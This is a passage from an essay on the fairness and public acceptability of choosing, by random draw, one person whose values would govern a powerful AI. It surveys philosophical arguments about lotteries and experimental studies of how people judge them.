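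Harsanyi's theorem also counts against the lottery once someone has won. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that combines people's values. An AI governed by the winner's values is an extreme case of such a combination, with a weight of 1 on the winner's utility and 0 on everyone else's. But everyone's weight has to be positive if society must prefer any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

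### Chances in proportion to numbers

Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, made a political case for random dictatorship, which he called lottery voting. He considered it democratic and egalitarian because everyone has the same chance of deciding the outcome. Majority voting can deny people that equal chance, since if five of nine people always vote together, the votes of the other four never matter.

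In one of his examples, three-quarters of a society are economisers, who always want the cheaper option, and a quarter are aesthetes, who would pay more for a beautiful environment. The society has four decisions to make. Majority voting gives all four to the economisers. Tossing a coin for each decision gives the aesthetes two on average, twice their share of the population. Lottery voting gives them one on average.

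The aesthetes still have a 32 percent chance of losing all four decisions, though only about a 0.3 percent chance of losing twenty in a row. Saunders accepted this risk because a minority that has lost every vote so far still has a real chance in the next one. With a single draw for control of a powerful AI, there is no next vote, and the aesthetes would have a 75 percent chance of losing everything for good.

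Saunders defended lottery voting only where majority voting would shut out a lasting minority and no option was terrible. He thought it was easier to justify when the stakes were fairly small and people trusted one another, as when friends choose a restaurant. To guard against extremists, he suggested letting courts strike down unjust results, or giving an option no chance unless at least 10 percent of voters supported it. Neither safeguard transfers easily to a powerful AI. Courts could not overrule the AI unless its designers had made it obey them. Since no two people want exactly the same future, no one person's complete values would have the support of 10 percent of humanity.

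Philosophers who see the value of lotteries disagree about which chances should be equal. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, held that the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one is to toss a coin, which gives all six the same chance of survival. Suppose 80 percent of people want one kind of future and 20 percent want another. Tossing a coin between the two would give everyone an even chance of getting what they want. Random dictatorship would give members of the larger group an 80 percent chance and members of the smaller group a 20 percent chance. Saunders would defend those odds, because he thought democracy required equal influence, not equal satisfaction.

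### What a one in eight billion chance is worth

Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, doubted that a chance of getting something can substitute for getting it. Suppose several hungry people want the only can of food, and the organisers first give everyone a can opener. Each person has a reason to take the opener, because they will need it if they win the can. But it would be a mean joke to tell the losers that at least they got an opener. Henning thought that a chance similarly matters beforehand, when you are working out what you can expect to get, but is worth nothing once you have lost.

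He also argued that treating the chance as an extra benefit counts it twice. The expected value of the AI lottery already includes your tiny chance of being drawn, so we cannot add more for the satisfaction of having had that chance.

A single vote can also have very little influence. If eight billion people voted between two options, and each was equally likely to choose either, one extra vote would decide the result about once in 110,000 such elections. If opinion leaned even slightly to one side, that chance would be practically zero, whereas a person's chance of being drawn in the lottery is the same whatever other people want. But voters can campaign, bargain and try again at the next election. Before a single permanent draw, people could also try to win others over, and each person they persuaded would raise their side's chances by one in eight billion. Afterwards, persuasion would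 help only if the drawn person's values led the AI to take other people's views into account.

Piller argued that critics like Henning had misread Broome, whose case for lotteries needs only the idea that giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally, not that chances are valuable in themselves. On this reading, the size of the chances doesn't affect how equal they are. But Broome also judged lotteries by their results, which get much worse as the number of people grows. A coin toss between two patients for a kidney gives half of them what they need, while the AI lottery does so for only one person in eight billion.

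*Let them Eat Chances* (Wasserman, 1996) also questions whether chances are goods. It begins with the US military draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970, which critics challenged because officials seemed not to have mixed the lots properly. Apparently nobody suspected the officials of knowingly favouring any group. If chances are goods that a government hands out, some men got less than their share, but they had little to complain about if the only purpose of a draw is to prevent favouritism.

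Drawing lots can prevent favouritism, which is a good reason to do it when the people in charge have something to gain. Henning pointed out that other methods can do this too, such as saving whichever person has the next birthday, and he thought that a rescuer might even be allowed to just pick someone. Picking someone is easier to accept from a stranger in a lifeboat than from AI developers who could pick themselves. Henning also noted that prejudice can enter before the coin toss, when people judge whose claims are equal. A sexist, for example, may not see a woman's claim as equal to a man's. In the AI lottery, the same prejudice could affect who gets a ticket.

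### Sharing the future instead

Broome's argument for lotteries applies to goods that people cannot share, such as a kidney. The future might be more like land, which people can share. How well sharing would work depends on what people want to do with their shares.

Suppose three people each rate having all the world's resources at 1 and none at 0. A lottery for everything is worth 1/3 to each of them. If the value of resources rises in proportion to the amount, an equal split is also worth 1/3, and nobody ends up with nothing. If the first resources matter most, so that value rises with the square root of a person's share, an equal split is worth 0.58 to each. The lottery is better only if people need nearly everything to achieve what they want. For example, if value rises with the square of a person's share, an equal split is worth 0.11.

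Sharing resources seems to work well for most personal wishes. People want health, a home, friends and interesting things to do, and a second house matters less to them than the first. A powerful AI might also have a great deal to share. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, which is more than twelve for every person alive.

Moral and religious wishes are harder to satisfy by dividing territory. Someone who wants no child anywhere to suffer cannot get this by governing twelve stars if children are suffering around other stars. Someone who wants all of humanity to worship together cannot get that from a share either. People would also need common rules about attacking their neighbours, creating new minds and letting people leave. On Earth, people with different values live in the same street and often in the same family, so dividing territory would leave many disputes unsettled.

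People could instead divide the decisions, so that different groups win on different issues. Saunders acknowledged that the results might not fit together. Majority voting has the same problem, because different majorities might vote to cut taxes, spend more on schools and spend more on defence when the budget allows only two of the three. Putting one person in charge of everything avoids such conflicts, but it gives up the fairness of letting everyone win something.

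A lottery for the whole future makes people gamble for many things they could have divided, just because they cannot divide everything. It would be fairer to divide what they can and to settle the common rules by some joint method, which might include drawing lots. A person chosen by lot would then decide much less than under random dictatorship.

### Claims to rule other people

Broome's theory also requires the claims to be equal. Suppose the residents of a street raffle off a house and give everyone one ticket, including the woman who owns it. She has a good complaint despite the equal chances, because her claim to the house was much stronger than anyone else's. People might make the same complaint about the AI lottery. You have a much stronger claim than a stranger to decide whom you marry, what you believe and where you live, but the lottery would give you both the same chance of deciding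 these things.

Broome thought that weaker claims should still get some chance, so a lottery might give the person with the stronger claim a better chance of winning, but not a guarantee. Piller discusses an objection from Brad Hooker, who imagined one person needing a medicine to save their life and another needing it to save a little finger. If a life matters a thousand times more, a weighted lottery would still leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving the finger and letting the person die. Hooker thought this was wrong. Piller argued that Broome's theory does not require it, because satisfying the stronger claim is fairer than holding a lottery when the claims are very unequal. If Piller is right, the theory supports leaving people in control of their own lives. It could support a lottery only for matters in which everyone has a similar stake, such as what to do with distant galaxies.

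Some people may have no claim to what they would like to control. As Piller notes, needing an onion does not give you a claim on just anyone who has one. A wish to decide how eight billion strangers live may be no better a basis for a claim, however sincere the wish, in which case the lottery would be distributing a right that nobody had.

Republican political philosophers have a further objection, based on domination. They hold that you are dominated if somebody can interfere in your life at will and you cannot check them, even if they never interfere. A slave with a gentle master is therefore still dominated. Saunders mentions that republicans such as Philip Pettit may see democracy as essential to freedom from domination. After the AI lottery, nearly eight billion people would be living under values they had not chosen, with no court or election through which to challenge them. They would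 be dominated even though they had had the same chance of being picked as the winner.

If the AI followed a fixed model of the drawn person's values and took no orders, that person might have no more control over it than anyone else. Nobody could then interfere with others on a whim, which removes part of the objection. But people would still live under something like a constitution that a stranger wrote and nobody could amend. A limited mandate with a right of appeal would answer the objection better, because people could contest the AI's decisions and eventually replace the values behind them.

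### Who gets no ticket

The lottery gives equal chances only to the people in it. If the population stays at eight billion and people live for 80 years, about 100 billion people will be born over the next thousand years, more than twelve for every person in the draw. They cannot be included, partly because who is born will depend on who wins. Elections exclude future people too, but later generations can usually repeal what earlier ones decided, which they could not do if the result of the draw were permanent.

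Children would have a similar complaint about an age limit of 18, which would exclude more than two billion people, roughly three in ten of those alive today. A ten-year-old who cannot vote this year will be able to vote in eight years, but would never have a chance of being chosen in a single draw with a permanent result.

Some theorists think that people's influence should depend on how much they have at stake. Saunders suggests that women might be entitled to a larger say in a decision that affects them more than men. A ten-year-old may have 70 more years to live under the AI and an 80-year-old perhaps eight, so on this view the child should have about nine times as many lottery tickets. But whether the child has a stronger claim depends on what people are entitled to. Piller argues that the young have a stronger claim to scarce medicine if everyone is entitled to a reasonably long life,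 but not if everyone is entitled only to treatment. Similarly, the child should get more tickets if people are entitled to shape the years they will live through, but everyone should get one ticket if they are entitled to equal standing as members of humanity.

Including animals in the lottery makes little sense. A hen has no views on how to run a civilisation, and an AI that tried to carry out one hen's wishes would probably do little for other hens. If animals have claims, they are claims to decent treatment, and a chance of being chosen is no substitute for that. The same may be true of infants.

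AI systems would raise another difficulty if some of them had interests of their own. A rule of one ticket per mind would invite cheating, because someone with enough computers could make a billion copies of a system that shared their values. Together, those copies would have an 11 percent chance of winning against eight billion people. Refusing tickets to all AI systems would prevent this but could be unfair to any with a real claim to one. A guaranteed minimum standard of treatment would protect such systems, as well as animals and future people, without anyone having to decide how many tickets they deserve.

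### When a fair lottery is the wrong choice

Even if none of these objections worked and the lottery were as fair as a lottery can be, holding it might still be wrong. In the case where you can save either five people or one, Broome concluded that you should save the five without tossing a coin, because the greater good of saving them outweighs the fairness of the toss.

We can do the same weighing with numbers for a group of 100 people who need someone to make their rules. They could draw one person at random. In 99 of the 100 possible draws, the result is worth 70 points to each of the others, but the remaining draw picks a member who would do great harm. They could instead accept a council that gives ten of them no say and is worth 60 points to each person. The council is less fair, so suppose we value the lottery's advantage in fairness at 10 points.

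| Loss to each person from the harmful draw | Each person's chance of being drawn | Average value of the lottery | Average value plus 10 for fairness | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 68.3 | 78.3 | Lottery |
| 1,000 | 1% | 59.3 | 69.3 | Lottery, because of fairness |
| 10,000 | 1% | −30.7 | −20.7 | Council |

Everyone has the same chance in all three rows, so the lottery is equally fair in each. The points for fairness are enough to make the lottery the better choice when the possible loss is 1,000, but when the loss is 10,000, the lottery is much worse than the council even with those points.

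Perhaps fairness should count for more when more is at stake, since cheating a person out of a kidney is worse than cheating them out of a biscuit. But to make the lottery better in the last row, its fairness would have to be worth more than 90 points, which is more than the whole value of an ordinary draw.

### Whether someone always has to decide

A defender of the lottery can reply that every alternative also lets someone decide for everybody else. If an AI combines people's values, someone has to choose the method. If people get shares of the universe, someone has to set the boundaries and write the common rules. If governments vote, someone has to decide how many votes each gets, and people whose governments ignore them have no say. Anyone who loses under one of these arrangements can complain that other people chose it, while the lottery at least does not favour the people who set it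 up.

This is a strong reply to a group that claims to be neutral while choosing a method that suits itself. It is less convincing as a defence of giving one person complete control, because choosing how a decision is made usually gives someone less power than making the decision. The designer of a voting system may tilt some outcomes, but voters still affect them and can demand a new system later, whereas the randomly chosen person's values would settle every outcome within the AI's reach.

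Even with a lottery, the designers would still have to decide who is eligible, how the AI works out what the chosen person wants, and whether anything is off limits. If they can make those decisions fairly enough for people to trust the draw, they may also be able to agree on common rules without a lottery.

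## How people judge lotteries when the stakes are grave

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to judge lotteries for hospital beds, kidneys and vaccines, and support was usually low. Nobody appears to have asked about drawing one person to set a powerful AI's values, so the evidence on whether people would trust such a draw comes from these smaller lotteries and from surveys about settling moral disagreements.

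### Tossing a coin for a life

*Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments with students in the Netherlands. In the main scenario, a car crash leaves a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man in critical condition, and the hospital has only one free place in intensive care. The man caused the crash, but he has more years ahead of him. One doctor would save the woman, another would save the man, and a third finds their arguments equally strong.

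Of 61 students who judged the arguments, 59 percent agreed with the third doctor. Another 58 students read that this doctor also recommended tossing a coin. They had to pick the most appropriate action, and only 17 percent chose the coin toss.

The students weren't necessarily inconsistent, because simply choosing one of two equally good options is not a mistake. But 53 percent of the second group chose to save the man, while only 25 percent of the first group thought he had the stronger case. Many people seem to prefer deciding for a weak reason to deciding for no reason.

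Keren and Teigen made the same comparison for a kidney transplant, for two researchers arguing over whose name should come first on an article, and for two friends choosing between a play and a concert.

| Decision | Judged the arguments equally strong | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 59% | 17% |
| Kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Order of authors | 42% | 30% |
| Evening out | 42% | 52% |

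The coin became more popular as the stakes fell. If the trend also held as the stakes rose, very few people would accept a random draw to decide the whole future, though that is a long way to extrapolate from four scenarios and a few hundred students.

The wording mattered as much as the stakes. In another version of the intensive care case, 30 percent of students chose to "toss a coin", but 67 percent of a similar group chose to "use a random device", and 78 percent of a third group chose to give both patients an equal chance. A pollster might therefore find strong support if the question asked whether everyone should have an equal chance to shape an AI's values, but very little if it described a computer picking a stranger's name.

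People also disliked the coin less when the alternatives looked worse. When the scenario stressed that neither doctor would give way, 48 percent of students chose the coin, compared with 23 percent in the standard version. In the kidney case, students rated the coin's acceptability 3.7 out of 10 when the doctor was a stranger to both patients, and 5.5 when the doctor was a distant relative of one of them. This is the most encouraging result for the AI lottery, because the developers who would otherwise choose an AI's values are not neutral.

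### What the students meant by fair

Keren and Teigen's subtitle calls coin tosses "inappropriate but fair", but the students called them fair only in a narrow sense. When 45 students had to name the fairest way to settle the intensive care case, 36 percent chose a coin toss. In another group at the same college, 31 percent chose it when the question did not mention fairness, so mentioning fairness made little difference.

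Other students rated the coin's fairness from 0 to 10. The average was 2.8 when the choice was between the woman and the young man, and only 3.5 when both patients were middle-aged women and nothing in the story favoured either. The coin ranked as fairest only when compared with other random methods, such as having a nurse draw a name.

Keren and Teigen concluded that people want a fair decision to give the parties equal chances and to be made by someone who weighs reasons. A coin toss meets only the first condition. They mention a Michigan judge whom the state's supreme court reprimanded for tossing a coin to decide where two girls would spend Christmas. The AI lottery would have the same defect, because the only reason anyone could give the losers for being governed by Dana's values is that the draw picked her.

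But these students were imagining themselves as the doctor, and part of what they disliked may have been shirking a duty. Keren and Teigen cite an earlier study in which people imagined being the trustee for two sisters who had inherited one valuable piano. In that study, 63 percent wanted somebody else to toss a coin for it, while 29 percent wanted to choose between the sisters themselves. Most people in the AI lottery would be candidates rather than organisers, so they would have no such duty.

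### Lotteries for vaccines and nuclear waste

*Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which 15,380 adults in 14 countries read about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of vaccine. Half read that the clinic would shuffle the nurses' names in a container and draw 500. The other half read that independent doctors would study the nurses' medical histories and select those they thought would benefit most. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the method they had read about was an appropriate way to allocate the vaccines.

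The lottery scored 37 on average and the committee 61. The committee scored higher in every country, but the lottery's score ranged from 21 in Chile and 22 in France to 50 in the United States, 61 in China and 62 in India. In most countries the most common rating for the lottery was 0. A worldwide draw would have to satisfy people in all these countries, and the Dutch students' answers are a poor guide to opinion in India or China.

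Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison probably favors the committee, because the description suggests that doctors can tell which nurses would benefit most. No committee has comparable expertise about whose values are best. But the nurses were in a far better position than anyone in the AI lottery, because each had an even chance of winning and those who lost could hope for a later delivery.

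Choosing a nuclear waste site is a closer match, because the decision lasts a very long time and burdens people who did not want it. Keren and Teigen describe a 1990s survey in which a large representative sample of Swiss people judged ways to choose a site. Only 26 percent found a lottery acceptable, and it ranked below negotiation, below a decision that needed parliament's approval, and below leaving the choice to foreign experts.

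### Accepting a bad result

Disliking a lottery beforehand is different from refusing to accept its result. Economists have studied acceptance with games in which players can reject an outcome at some cost to themselves. *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries* (Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, 2006) describes two such games. In the first, two players gain by agreeing but want different agreements, like Ana and Ben with their holiday. Players accepted and rejected an unbiased lottery in much the same pattern as an even-handed division. In the second, where chance determined the offer, players accepted a lopsided offer more readily if the draw had been unbiased than if it had favoured one side.

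Even a very small chance can make people more accepting. Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2008) studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players who had a 1 percent chance of becoming the proposer accepted offers more often than players who had no chance, even though they received lower offers. A chance in eight billion of winning the AI lottery might have some of this effect too. But a ticket in that lottery is worth almost nothing, while a 1 percent chance in each of the game's 20 rounds would give a player an 18 percent chance of proposing at least once.

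This result also shows why acceptance is poor evidence of fairness. The players with a small chance accepted less money, and the proposers kept more. A government or company could likewise use a token lottery to get people to submit to an arrangement that was bad for them.

Stronger parties may not accept a draw. *Parity Promotes Peace*, an experiment on conflict over something that cannot be divided, let participants settle the matter with a fair coin. The coin reduced conflict but did not end it, and it helped more when the two sides were evenly matched. The parties to a dispute over a powerful AI would be very unevenly matched. A government that could seize the AI would give up a good chance of control in return for one ticket per citizen.

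If the AI could overcome any opposition, it would not need the losers to obey once it was running. Public attitudes would matter mostly before the draw, when voters could still forbid the lottery, engineers could refuse to build the system, and other countries could threaten to attack it.

### Why support for citizens' assemblies is weak evidence

Supporters of the lottery might point to citizens' assemblies, which governments fill by lot and which many people like. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 randomly selected members, who heard experts and campaigners, debated, and recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. The change took effect only after parliament had put it to a referendum and a majority had voted for it.

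People who approve of citizens' assemblies are approving of a random sample that gives advice. The sample is large enough to protect against an unlucky draw. Suppose 30 percent of people hold a view that the rest detest. Drawing one person would put one of them in control 30 percent of the time, but they would form a majority of a 99-member assembly less than once in 10,000 draws. Assembly members also have to explain themselves to people who disagree with them, and the public can ignore what they recommend. The AI lottery would have none of these features unless designers added them, so support for assemblies is weak evidence about whether people would accept it.

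### Whose values people would give an AI

The surveys closest to this subject come from Marius Hobbhahn and Eric Landgrebe, who wanted to know whether people who disagree about morals could agree on how to settle their disagreements. In 2022, they asked roughly 1,000 Americans how strongly they agreed that each of seven methods leads to good social policy. The methods, which they called reflection mechanisms, included a democratically elected government and a debate between well-intentioned experts. On average, people agreed with all seven, and most strongly with democracy. Agreement fell when participants had to assume that a method had reached the opposite of their own view on abortion, but on average they still agreed with every method except relying on friends and family.

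None of the seven methods was a lottery, and there is reason to doubt that people would tolerate a lottery as they tolerated these. Most participants expected each method to bring society a little closer to what they already believed, and those who expected this more strongly also tended to like the method more. People might expect the same of a stranger who reflected for a long time, but would find that harder to expect of a stranger's present opinions.

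In a follow-up survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe looked for conditions that would lower agreement. Agreement fell when they described the decision-makers as having different moral or political views from the participant. It also fell sharply when they replaced the wise and benevolent people of an imagined future society with equally wise and benevolent AIs. The lottery has both features, since an AI would carry out the values of someone many people disagreed with. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, the workshop paper on these two surveys, still concludes that people may support aligning AI to such a method rather than to individual beliefs.

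A third survey, published in 2023, asked 1,000 Americans directly what instructions an AI should follow if it were smarter than the smartest people. The AI was a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot worker. *Aligned with who*, a summary of the results, lists the five options from most to least popular:

1. Consider many possible outcomes and do what the AI believes is best for society.
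2. Ask a wide range of people what they prefer, or, about equally popular, do what the AI's users would want after thinking for a very long time.
3. Follow the values of the people using the AI.
4. Follow whatever instructions the company that made it chooses.

Following the users' own values was popular for the assistant but unpopular for the government adviser, where a few people's values would affect everyone else. The adviser case is the closest any of the three surveys came to random dictatorship, and it suggests that people object to one person's values governing others. But the users in the survey had their position because of their jobs, and people might feel differently about someone chosen by lot.

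The most popular option is also the vaguest, because everyone can support the best outcome for society while picturing a different one, and the AI is left to decide who is right. Its popularity is odd given how much distrust of AI decision-makers the follow-up survey found. *Aligned with who* suggests that the setting may explain the difference, because the follow-up described a world in which AIs made all the decisions.

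More recently, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) classifies people's written answers by the values they want or do not want in AI systems. A list of these values would help an AI understand people, but two people can want the same things from an AI and still disagree about who should decide when those things conflict.

### A survey about the lottery itself

Researchers could find out what people think of the lottery by borrowing the design of the vaccine experiment, in which each participant read about only one method and so could not adjust their answer to fit another. Half of the participants might read about a computer drawing one person from everyone alive, and half about it drawing an assembly of 1,000. Half of each group could read that the result would be permanent, and half that it would last ten years. Researchers could also vary the wording, presenting the draw to half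 of the participants as an equal chance for everyone and to the other half as a computer picking a name.

That makes eight versions. With 2,000 participants in a country, 250 people would read each version, but every comparison could use the whole sample, with 1,000 people on each side. The margin of error for a difference in the share who approved would be about 4 percentage points. Additional groups could judge control by the developers or a vote among governments, since people accept a coin toss more readily when they distrust whoever would otherwise decide.

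The questions should ask separately whether the method is fair, whether it is appropriate, and whether the participant would go along with the result. Researchers could then announce an imaginary winner whose religion or politics the participant opposes, and ask again. A large drop would mean that the first answers measured approval of equal chances more than willingness to accept the result. Participants would also need to understand what they were judging. The descriptions in the 2023 survey had to be rewritten until a fifth trial run showed that people understood what the imagined AI could do.

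Prior consent might also change the answers. *Mutual agreement and procedural fairness*, an experiment that economists in Heidelberg and Nottingham ran in 2025, tests the idea that even a biased lottery can seem fair if everyone involved has agreed to it. Eight billion people will never agree unanimously, but some survey participants could read that 60 percent of the world had voted for the draw and others that 95 percent had, to test whether a larger majority makes the losers more willing to accept it.
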